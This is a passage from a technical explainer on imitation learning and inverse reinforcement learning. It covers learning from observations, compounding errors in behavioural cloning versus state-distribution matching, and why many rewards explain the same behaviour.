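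Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly what the learner loses by not seeing actions. Let $\rho(a \mid s,s')$ be the probability that an agent took action $a$, given that it went from $s$ to $s'$. Using reverse KL to measure mismatch,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_L(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_E(s,a)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_L(s,s') \,\|\, \rho_E(s,s')\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_L(a \mid s,s') \,\|\, \rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big].$$

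The proof compares the learner's and expert's distributions of the triple $(s,a,s')$. Once $s$ and $a$ are known, the next state adds no mismatch, because the learner and expert share the same dynamics. The mismatch in triples therefore equals the left-hand side. Considering the transition $(s,s')$ first and then the action splits the same mismatch into the two terms on the right.

Suppose an expert goes clockwise round the ring, walking on 75% of its moves and running on the rest. A learner that always walks clockwise matches the expert's transitions exactly, so the first term on the right is zero. The last term is $\log \tfrac43$, or about 0.29. The difference between walking and running affects the return only if the reward depends on the action, for example through the energy it uses.

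If only one action can produce each transition, the last term is always zero and seeing the actions adds nothing. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) gives the same condition for recovering a unique policy, and notes that random outcomes can make it unclear which action produced a transition. The policy may still be recoverable from how often each transition occurs. With the door that sticks on a quarter of attempts, an agent that stays put may have tried to leave, but if it leaves on 30% of its steps, it must be trying on 40% of them. The policy can't be recovered if some mixture of other actions leads to the same next states with the same probabilities as the expert's action. For instance, if one action moves the agent left or right with equal probability, a learner can produce the same transitions by choosing "left" and "right" equally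 often.

Yang and colleagues tested their result in a gridworld where they varied the number of actions that led to the same move. With one action per move, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward, but GAIfO fell further behind as the number of equivalent actions grew. They also compared methods on simulated control tasks. Their method, IDDM, uses no expert actions, but adds a bonus for randomness in the learner's actions and in the states it visits. They proved that this bonus limits the last term of the equation when the dynamics are deterministic.

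| Task | States only | Transitions (GAIfO) | Transitions plus bonus (IDDM) | State-action pairs (GAIL) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 198 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Double pendulum | 1,089 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,023 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,897 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −5,062 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

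Matching transitions worked better than matching single states on most of the harder tasks, and GAIL beat GAIfO on all of them. But missing information can't explain the whole gap between GAIL and GAIfO. On Hopper, IDDM did as well as GAIL without using expert actions, so the demonstrations must have contained enough information, and GAIfO failed to use it. GAIfO's score on the double pendulum had a standard deviation of about 4,500, larger than its average, which suggests unstable training. Ant is the best candidate for a loss of information, since even IDDM reached only about half of GAIL's score there.

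*On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that in deterministic robot environments the last term approaches zero, so the actions hardly matter. But even if each action has only one outcome, several actions could share it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot hand with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

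If the learner and the expert are both stationary, matching transitions also fixes the probability of every sequence of states, which is the chance of the starting state multiplied by the chance of each step. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) minimise the mismatch between whole sequences and show that this has the same optimum as matching transitions. Their method needs no adversary, and its estimate of the remaining mismatch helps engineers choose among trained policies when they have no reward for scoring them.

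### When the expert remembers

People often act on what happened earlier, so their policies are not stationary. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that with a discount factor below 1, every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. The formula for recovering a policy from its occupancy measure gives this stationary policy. The two policies therefore have the same expected return under every reward, but other properties of their returns can be very different.

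Suppose a task lasts ten steps, without discounting, and at each step the agent chooses between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. The expert flips a coin at the start. On heads it takes the rewarded action at all ten steps, and on tails it never does. A learner flips a new coin at every step and takes the rewarded action whenever it lands heads. At each step both agents take the rewarded action with probability one half, so their occupancy measures are identical, and both earn 5 on average.

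| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 1.6 |
| Chance of earning nothing | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 |

A discriminator that receives one state-action pair at a time can't detect the difference, however many demonstrations it has. A larger network wouldn't help the learner either if its only input were the current state.

Even the average length of a run can differ between the expert and a copy that matches its discounted visits. In an example adapted from Laroche and colleagues, an expert always continues once and then stops, so every run has two steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expert makes 1 discounted visit to "continue" and 0.5 to "stop". To match these, a stationary copy continues with probability $\tfrac23$ at each step, so its runs last three steps on average. The discounted visits match despite the longer average because discounting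 gives little weight to the copy's occasional long runs.

### Matching the distribution of returns

These differences matter when the expert cares about risk, as an investor or a driver might. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, proposed that the learner match the whole distribution of the expert's returns. They measure the mismatch by the transport distance, which is the smallest average amount by which returns must shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the coin example, this distance is about 3.8.

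The coin-flipping expert uses memory to take a gamble, but memory can also remove risk. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, the agent first earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses a second reward of 1 or 0. The expert chooses 1 only if it got 0 before, so its return is always exactly 1. A policy that doesn't remember the first reward earns a total of 1 only half the time, however it chooses, so its returns are a transport distance of 0.5 from the expert's.

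In both examples, the learner needs to remember only the total reward so far. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, in general, some policy that depends only on the state, the time and the reward so far has exactly the expert's distribution of returns. This policy takes each action as often as the expert does in the same state, at the same time and with the same total. In the coin example, the learner can use the total after one step to work out how the expert's coin landed and choose its actions for the remaining nine steps. Because the number of possible totals can be huge, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of some small number $\theta$. For a task of $H$ steps, this adds an error of at most $H\theta$.

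They built two algorithms on this idea. RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the rounded total added to the state. RS-KT, which requires known dynamics, estimates the distribution of the expert's returns from the demonstrations, then uses a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed transport distance, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

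Lazzati and Metelli tested both on 50 random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps. For comparison, they also tested ordinary cloning and MIMIC-MD, a standard imitation method that uses known dynamics. The table shows the average transport distance from the expert's returns, which could range from 0 to 5.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000, expert without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
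| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

The methods without memory stopped improving at an error of about 0.07, while the others kept getting closer to the expert. That error is small on a scale of 5, so memory made only a modest difference in these random tasks, although the gap was larger in longer ones. When the expert had no memory, ordinary cloning was slightly better than the rest. RS-KT was also sensitive to rounding. With $\theta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.05, its error after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.106, worse than ordinary cloning.

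The main drawback is that both algorithms need to know the expert's reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Lazzati and Metelli proved that if the dynamics are known, a moderate number of demonstrations contains enough information to find a policy that matches the expert's distribution of returns under every reward at once, but they have no practical algorithm for doing so.

Matching the probabilities of whole trajectories would also work for every reward, but it can require far more data. An expert with memory may respond differently to every history, and each demonstration shows its response to only one. In Lazzati and Metelli's worst case, with 11 states and ten steps, almost a billion demonstrations cannot guarantee a close match. Matching returns is easier because the transport distance hardly changes when two trajectories with nearly equal returns swap probabilities.

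## Does matching visited states work better than copying actions?

Behavioural cloning trains the learner only in states that the expert visited, while matching also uses the states the learner reaches on its own. In the experiments with GAIL, matching usually performed better than cloning when demonstrations were scarce. Whether this holds in general depends on how mistakes add up over a run.

### How small mistakes compound

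When a driving policy trained to copy an expert's actions drifts towards the kerb, it encounters views that were not in the demonstrations. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of these *compounding errors*, the bound on the learner's loss grows with the square of the length of the task.

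Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert is deterministic. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's runs. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert would, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $T\epsilon$. A mistake can cost at most the reward for the whole run, which is $T$. Hence

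$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_L) \le T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon.$$

For example, a learner on a cliff path earns 1 for each step on the path and nothing from the moment it steps off. If it steps off with probability 0.001 at every step, it loses 0.055 on average over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100 steps, so a task ten times as long makes the loss 89 times as large.

The loss can reach the bound. Suppose the learner steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs after that. Its average error over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses a tenth of its runs completely, so its expected loss is 10, which is exactly $T^2\epsilon$. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of example to prove that the quadratic bound can't be improved for any method that trains only on the expert's recordings. The paper counts ValueDICE among these methods, although ValueDICE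 was designed to match distributions.

### Why the bound for matching is linear

The return over $T$ steps is $T$ times the average reward per step, so if no allowed reward gives the expert an average advantage of more than $\epsilon$ per step, the learner's return is at most $T\epsilon$ below the expert's. The bound follows directly because the learner's visited states already include the consequences of its mistakes. On the cliff path, state matching counts every step at the bottom as a mismatch, whereas cloning counts only the step off the edge.

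The true reward has to be among the allowed ones, and the demonstrations have to give good estimates of the expert's averages. The learner must also make the mismatch small, which is harder than it sounds because $\epsilon$ means something different in the two bounds. To keep the average mismatch to 0.001 over 100 steps, the learner can lose only 0.1 in total, so it can step off the cliff only about once in 50,000 steps, compared with once in 1,000 for the cloned policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such unforgiving tasks, the chance of a wrong action has to shrink as the task gets longer, even for a learner that matches the expert's visited states.

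Matching visited states also poses a harder search problem. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a tree. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million possible runs. Copying actions only requires choosing among four actions at each of the ten states the expert visited, or 40 options in total.

### Asking the expert for corrections

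If the expert is available during training, it can show the learner how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Clone the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the learner and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
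4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and go back to step 2.

Let $\epsilon$ now be the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we replace the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the run, each replacement raises the return by at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. Over all $T$ steps, the learner therefore loses at most $uT\epsilon$ relative to the expert.

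If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task. But on the cliff path, $u$ can be as large as $T$ because even the expert can't climb back up, so the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs someone to label the learner's states, often for many rounds, because the number of rounds the guarantee requires grows nearly in proportion to $uT$.

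### Testing two explanations

With unlimited data, cloning and adversarial matching both recover the expert's policy, so their objectives alone don't explain why matching did better with a few demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, identified two differences between cloning and AIRL, the adversarial method that minimises reverse KL. AIRL matches the states the learner visits to the expert's, while cloning matches only the actions in the expert's states. Cloning also uses forward KL, which penalises leaving out something the expert does, whereas reverse KL penalises doing something the expert doesn't.

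Either difference could explain the results. Matching states might help because rewards in common tasks depend more on the state than on the action. Reverse KL might help because, with little data, doing one thing well works better than attempting everything the expert does.

Forward KL between state-action distributions splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_E(s,a) \,\|\, \rho_L(s,a)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[\rho_E(s) \,\|\, \rho_L(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_L(\cdot \mid s)\big].$$

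Cloning minimises the last term. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, a variant of AIRL with a different reward, to minimise the left-hand side. FAIRL therefore uses the same direction of KL as cloning but also matches states. If AIRL's advantage came from reverse KL, FAIRL should do much worse than AIRL.

They trained experts on four simulated robots and recorded 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from each. They kept only one state-action pair in 20 from every demonstration, as is usual in tests of adversarial methods. They trained each method with three random seeds, saved the version with the best return in 10 test runs, and scored it on 50 more. The table gives average returns when the learner always takes its most likely action.

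| Method (demonstrations) | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (4) | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (4) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (4) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning (16) | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| AIRL (16) | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| FAIRL (16) | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| Cloning (32) | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
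| AIRL (32) | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL (32) | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger (32) | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL did as well as AIRL and far better than cloning, so Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that most of the advantage comes from matching states. DAgger's results fit this explanation, because it also trains on the states the learner visits. Its scores were slightly higher than those of AIRL and FAIRL, but the expert labelled every state in its 200 rounds of 8,000 steps, a total of 1.6 million labels.

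The gap between cloning and the other methods is too large to blame on chance, even with only three seeds. The differences between AIRL and FAIRL are less reliable. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that either can perform better with enough tuning, and that good settings for FAIRL can be harder to find. They draw no conclusion about whether reverse KL helps, because testing that would require experts who perform the same task in several distinct ways. The comparison between forward and reverse KL is also imperfect, because FAIRL's updates do not follow the exact gradient of forward KL.

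A more serious limitation is that the subsampling put cloning at a disadvantage. A run of 1,000 steps yields only 50 pairs, so 32 demonstrations provide 1,600 pairs instead of 32,000. AIRL and FAIRL received the same pairs but could make up for the missing ones through practice. The recorded actions also contained random noise, because the researchers sampled them from the expert's policy. The experiment therefore shows that matching works much better when expert data are very scarce, but not how cloning would have done with the complete recordings.

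### Drawing the target by hand

The target states for state matching need not come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote short programs that generated points in a chosen shape, then trained a policy to visit states with that distribution. A simulated point learned to trace a figure of eight and a spiral, and a robot arm with seven joints learned to draw a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder.

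Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried two pushing tasks. In the first, the target consisted of lines from the arm's starting position to an object, plus a cloud of points around the goal. The arm learned to push the object towards the goal, although they say it did far worse than reinforcement learning with the task's own reward. In the second, a robot learned to push a block all around a chosen area of a table without letting it leave.

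A hand-drawn target distribution may violate the conservation law, in which case the learner can only approximate it. Targets made of separate regions are especially difficult because the learner may never find some of them.

### The case for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning is better suited to long tasks than the quadratic bound had seemed for years to imply. They studied cloning with *log loss*, which trains the policy to give the expert's recorded actions the highest possible probability. Developers usually train language models to predict text in the same way.

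Their main idea is to count runs that contain a mistake, not individual mistakes. For deterministic policies, a simple version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the expert's policy is one of $M$ candidates, and the learner picks a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of $n$ demonstrations. A candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $p$ of runs passes this test with probability at most $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no such candidate passes if

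$$p = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{M}{\delta}.$$

If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the learner loses at most $pR$. With 1,000 candidates, 100 demonstrations and a failure probability of 0.05, it loses at most about a tenth of $R$, regardless of the run's length. If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the bound on the loss grows linearly with the length of the task.

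This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound. For a given error rate per step, the loss is greatest when every mistake happens in a different run. But if a learner makes mistakes in a fraction $p$ of runs, its error rate reaches $p$ only when it errs at every step of those runs. The older analysis combined the highest error rate with the most harmful way of spreading the mistakes, which can't occur together.

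The result depends on three conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. If it can't, an unavoidable error at each step may still compound.
- It must use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the task, and the loss can be quadratic again.
- The expert must be deterministic. With a random expert, the loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

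Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy, no imitation method can improve on these rates in general, even if it can question the expert during training. Practice can still help in particular tasks. In one of their examples, a learner can find out which policy the expert is using by visiting a state that the expert never visits, so recordings of the expert don't contain this information.

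Experiments varied the length of the task while keeping the range of total reward fixed. Cloning's loss did not grow significantly with task length on a walking robot or in the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow when a language model had to close brackets in the correct order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated expert.

The walker result contrasts with cloning's failure on a similar robot in the 2019 experiments. One likely reason is that Foster and colleagues kept every step of their demonstrations and recorded the expert's average action without noise. They also gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly.

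### When actions are continuous

When actions are real numbers, such as steering angles or motor forces, a learner almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. The chance that the two differ somewhere in a run is then 100%, even if the difference is tiny, so a guarantee based on avoiding any difference is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that tiny differences can grow exponentially, even in systems that are stable without any control.

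A learner can make a deviation grow by correcting it in the wrong direction. Suppose $x$ measures how far a robot is from its path and $u$ is the correction it applies. In one system the next deviation is $0.6x + u$, and in another it is $0.6x - u$. Both systems are stable without correction, since the deviation shrinks by 40% at each step. To return to the path in one step, an expert would choose $u = -0.6x$ in the first system and $u = 0.6x$ in the second. But if a learner uses the first expert's policy in the second system, the deviation grows by 20% at each step, and an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 38 steps.

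If the experts never leave the path, the learner cannot tell from their recordings which system it is in. In this example, the learner could stay safe by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues built a larger example in which doing nothing fails to match the actions the expert demonstrated. There, the ratio of the learner's error in use to its error on the expert's data grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

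This lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth policy that depends on the current state and has the same random noise in every state. That includes inverse reinforcement learning without practice. Changing the objective from copying actions to matching distributions therefore isn't enough to avoid the bound. The learner must also either observe the effects of its own actions or use a different kind of policy.

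Modern robot learning often uses *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise and can represent several distinct options in the same state. Another common method is *action chunking*, in which the learner predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without reacting to what happens in between. This gives a stable system time to correct itself. On the difficult system from the proof, standard cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Doing nothing led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but to smaller errors than all of them by the end.

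Better data can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path and the expert's policy keeps the system stable. But if the system is unstable when left alone, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for any method that uses only ordinary recordings of the expert.

### What practice costs

Matching replaces some of the expert data with practice. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out when this is worthwhile. Their learner uses practice to build a model of the environment and uses the demonstrations only to choose among possible rewards. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards, whereas the number cloning needs grows with the logarithm of the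 number of possible policies.

Suppose the expert is heading for one of 100 rooms in a building whose layout the learner does not know. There are 100 possible rewards, one for each destination, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6. If the learner can choose one of four moves in each room, there are $4^{100}$ possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is 139. By this measure, matching visited states needs about one-thirtieth as many demonstrations as copying actions, because the learner can explore the building on its own. The advantage disappears if the possible rewards are as complicated as the possible policies.

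Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, found that matching can improve faster with more data if the training objective penalizes both large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy. The table shows how the amount of data needed grows as the allowed error $\epsilon$ shrinks. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the data needed if it grows as $1/\epsilon$, and quadruples it if it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

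| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with log loss | Deterministic | $1/\epsilon$ | None |
| Cloning with log loss | Any | $1/\epsilon^2$ | None |
| Matching (Li and colleagues) | Any | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Matching with two penalties (Zhou and colleagues) | Any | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

Zhou and colleagues measure error as a gap in the penalised objective rather than the plain difference in return, so the amount of data their method needs is not directly comparable with the others. They also point out that practice is not always necessary, because cloning can succeed without it. Li and colleagues proved that hard tasks require a minimum amount of practice, but this minimum falls exponentially as the number of demonstrations rises.

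### Cloning first, then matching

In earlier experiments, cloning the expert first and then improving the policy by matching visited states barely reduced the practice needed, because the cloned policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward, which starts out random even though the policy is already well trained. The first updates therefore push the policy in arbitrary directions.

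Their solution is to initialise the reward from the cloned policy too:

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s).$$

If the expert maximises its reward plus causal entropy, the logarithm of its action probabilities differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state. This doesn't affect the difference in return between any two policies, so it is harmless here. Cloning approximates the expert's probabilities, so their logarithm under the cloned policy gives the learner a sensible starting reward without extra training.

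Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks with three seeds each. It learned at least as fast as the best competing methods on all eight tasks, and on four of them it came close to the expert's performance with much less practice. Pretraining only the policy helped little compared with starting from scratch and made training unstable on two tasks.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It applies only to environments with few enough states to list, and it includes a factor for how much more often the cloned policy visits any state than the expert does. That factor is infinite if the cloned policy can reach a state the expert never visits, so the guarantee fails in the situation where compounding error makes matching most useful. Xu and colleagues' method still worked well in the experiments, perhaps because later practice can correct a poor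 starting reward.

### Choosing between them

Cloning is the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful and complete, and the learner can represent what the expert does. Swamy and colleagues compared cloning with matching on two simulated robots. On one, cloning needed far more data than matching to reach a good policy, but with enough data it performed as well as the expert on both. Cloning is also the natural choice if practice would be slow or dangerous, such as on a real vehicle in traffic. Engineers can then reduce the risk of compounding error by recording demonstrations that start slightly off course, so that the expert shows how to recover.

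Matching visited states is worthwhile when expert data are scarce and the learner has a fast, accurate simulator. It also helps when the learner is too simple to copy the expert exactly, because the learner can find out through practice which mistakes have serious consequences. DAgger is better than either matching or copying if the expert can answer many questions and recover from the learner's mistakes.

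## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

A learner can match the states the expert visits without knowing the expert's reward. But sometimes we want to know the reward itself. A bank might need it to predict how its customers would respond to a change in the economy, and a biologist might use it to understand what an animal is trying to achieve. Both could observe the behaviour perfectly and still not know the reward, because many rewards produce the same behaviour.

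Suppose we know the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly, so that any ambiguity about the reward isn't due to a shortage of data. A reward is *identifiable* if this knowledge determines it, possibly up to harmless changes such as adding a constant. Whether a reward is identifiable depends on how the expert chooses actions. An *optimal* expert only takes actions with the highest expected return. A *maximum-entropy* expert maximises its expected return plus $\lambda$ times its causal entropy, where the *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how random its choices are. It takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes.

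| Change to the reward | Optimal expert | Maximum-entropy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Set every reward to zero | Fits any behaviour | Fits only the most random behaviour |
| Double every reward | Undetectable | Detectable if we know the temperature |
| Add the same constant everywhere | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Change rewards in reachable states the expert never visits | Undetectable within limits | Does not arise |
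| Shift weight between features that always coincide | Undetectable | Undetectable |

### Zero, scale and unvisited states

Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that the zero reward fits any expert assumed to be optimal. A reward of 1 for doing what the expert did and 0 for anything else also fits, and is no more informative. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) object that such examples have given the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. If we assume the expert in the two rooms has an entropy bonus, the zero reward would make it stay or move with equal probability, so seeing it go to B two thirds of the time rules out the zero reward.

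The example from here on is that expert, which chooses B with probability $\tfrac23$ from either room. This is the same policy that maximum causal entropy gave for the alternating expert. With a discount factor of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and a reward that depends only on the room, B is therefore again worth 1.39 more per step than A.

Doubling the reward would not change what an optimal expert does, but it would make this expert choose B 80% of the time. Doubling the temperature as well would return this to two thirds. We can therefore infer only the ratio of reward to temperature from behaviour, and an expert who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can behave exactly like one who cares less and is more careful. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) follow the usual convention of setting the temperature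 to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

An optimal expert's behaviour also doesn't fully determine the rewards in states it avoids. Suppose room B gives a reward of 1 per step and has a second door, to a room C that the expert never enters. The reward in C could be anything from minus a million to 1 per step. It could even be 1,000 per step if going through the door carried a penalty of at least 999. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, rewards in unvisited states can vary freely as long as no route to those states becomes attractive.

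A maximum-entropy expert would occasionally go through the door to C, and we could infer the reward there from how often it did so. With unlimited data, only the rewards of unreachable states would remain unknown. With limited data, C's reward could also remain unknown, because the data might contain no visits to C. If entering C were worth 10 less than staying in B, the expert would enter it about once for every 22,000 times it stayed.

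### Potential shaping

Some changes to the reward escape detection even when the expert visits every state. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add its discounted change to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run, the added terms cancel in the same way as in ValueDICE, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

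Suppose that in the two rooms, each step in B earns 1 and each step in A earns 0, and that the potential is 10 in B and 0 in A. With a discount factor of 0.5, the new reward for moving from A to B is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Each step spent staying in B earns $1 + 5 - 10 = -4$, and leaving B earns $1 - 10 = -9$. Although the new reward penalises every step in B, an agent that moves there and stays still gets $5 - 4 \times (0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 1$, the same return as before. An agent that changes rooms at every step also gets the same return as before, $5 \times \tfrac43 - 9 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. Because runs start in A, where the potential is zero, no policy's return changes.

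Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With this discount factor, a potential of $-6$ in both rooms adds 3 to the reward at every step. As with GAIL's survival bias, adding a constant is harmless only if runs never end, or if the rewards continue in an absorbing state.

### All the rewards that fit

For a maximum-entropy expert, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left once we fix the temperature. The argument starts from the softmax policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$. Taking logs and writing $Q$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

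$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

We know everything on the right except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that $V$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward under which the expert's policy is best, and every reward that fits comes from some choice of $V$. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With two rooms and two actions in each, there are four rewards to find, but the policy supplies only one independent probability per room, so two numbers remain free.

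The table applies the formula to the expert who chooses B two thirds of the time, with three choices of $V$.

| $V$ in A and B | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −1.10 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| 0 and 1.39 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0 and −10 | −1.10 | 4.59 | −5.41 | −11.10 |

All three rewards lead to the same policy. The first is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The second depends only on the room and makes B worth 1.39 more than A. The third is the first with a potential of 10 on B. Inference by Lagrange multipliers would return whichever of them its features can express.

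Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who first proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, where the same equations apply.

Skalse and colleagues found another ambiguity when a reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose the door between the rooms sticks on a quarter of attempts. An agent that earns 1 for every attempt behaves the same as one that earns 4 when the door sticks and nothing when it opens, because only the average reward per attempt affects its choice.

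### Warm and bright

Engineers often restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features. This rules out many potentials but can add another ambiguity. Suppose room B is warm and bright, room A is cold and dark, and the reward has one weight for warmth and one for brightness. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ all give 1 in B and 0 in A. They fit any expert equally well, since they are the same reward in these two rooms. They would differ in a warm, dark room, where they would give 1, 0 and 2.

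An algorithm that prefers small weights would choose $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and predict a reward of $\tfrac12$ there. That prediction comes from the preference for small weights, not from the demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks of fixed length, including those with continuous states and actions, a change in the weights is undetectable exactly when it changes the reward by potential shaping, ignoring state-action pairs that have zero probability. Adding 1 to the weight on warmth and subtracting 1 from the weight on brightness is undetectable because it leaves the reward unchanged in both rooms. The weights can also be ambiguous when the features never coincide. With a discount factor of 0.5 and separate features for entering, staying in and leaving B, adding $(5,-5,-10)$ to their weights is undetectable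 because it is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 10 on B.

They also proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, but their measure ignores error in undetectable directions. More demonstrations would determine the sum of the weights on warmth and brightness more precisely, but would not help determine the difference between them.

### Observing the same preferences twice

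We could settle the question about warmth by watching the expert near a warm, dark room. Similarly, we can address potential shaping by watching the expert under a different discount factor or different dynamics. The amount that shaping adds to each reward depends on both, so a change that had no effect on behaviour in the original setting will usually have one in the new setting.

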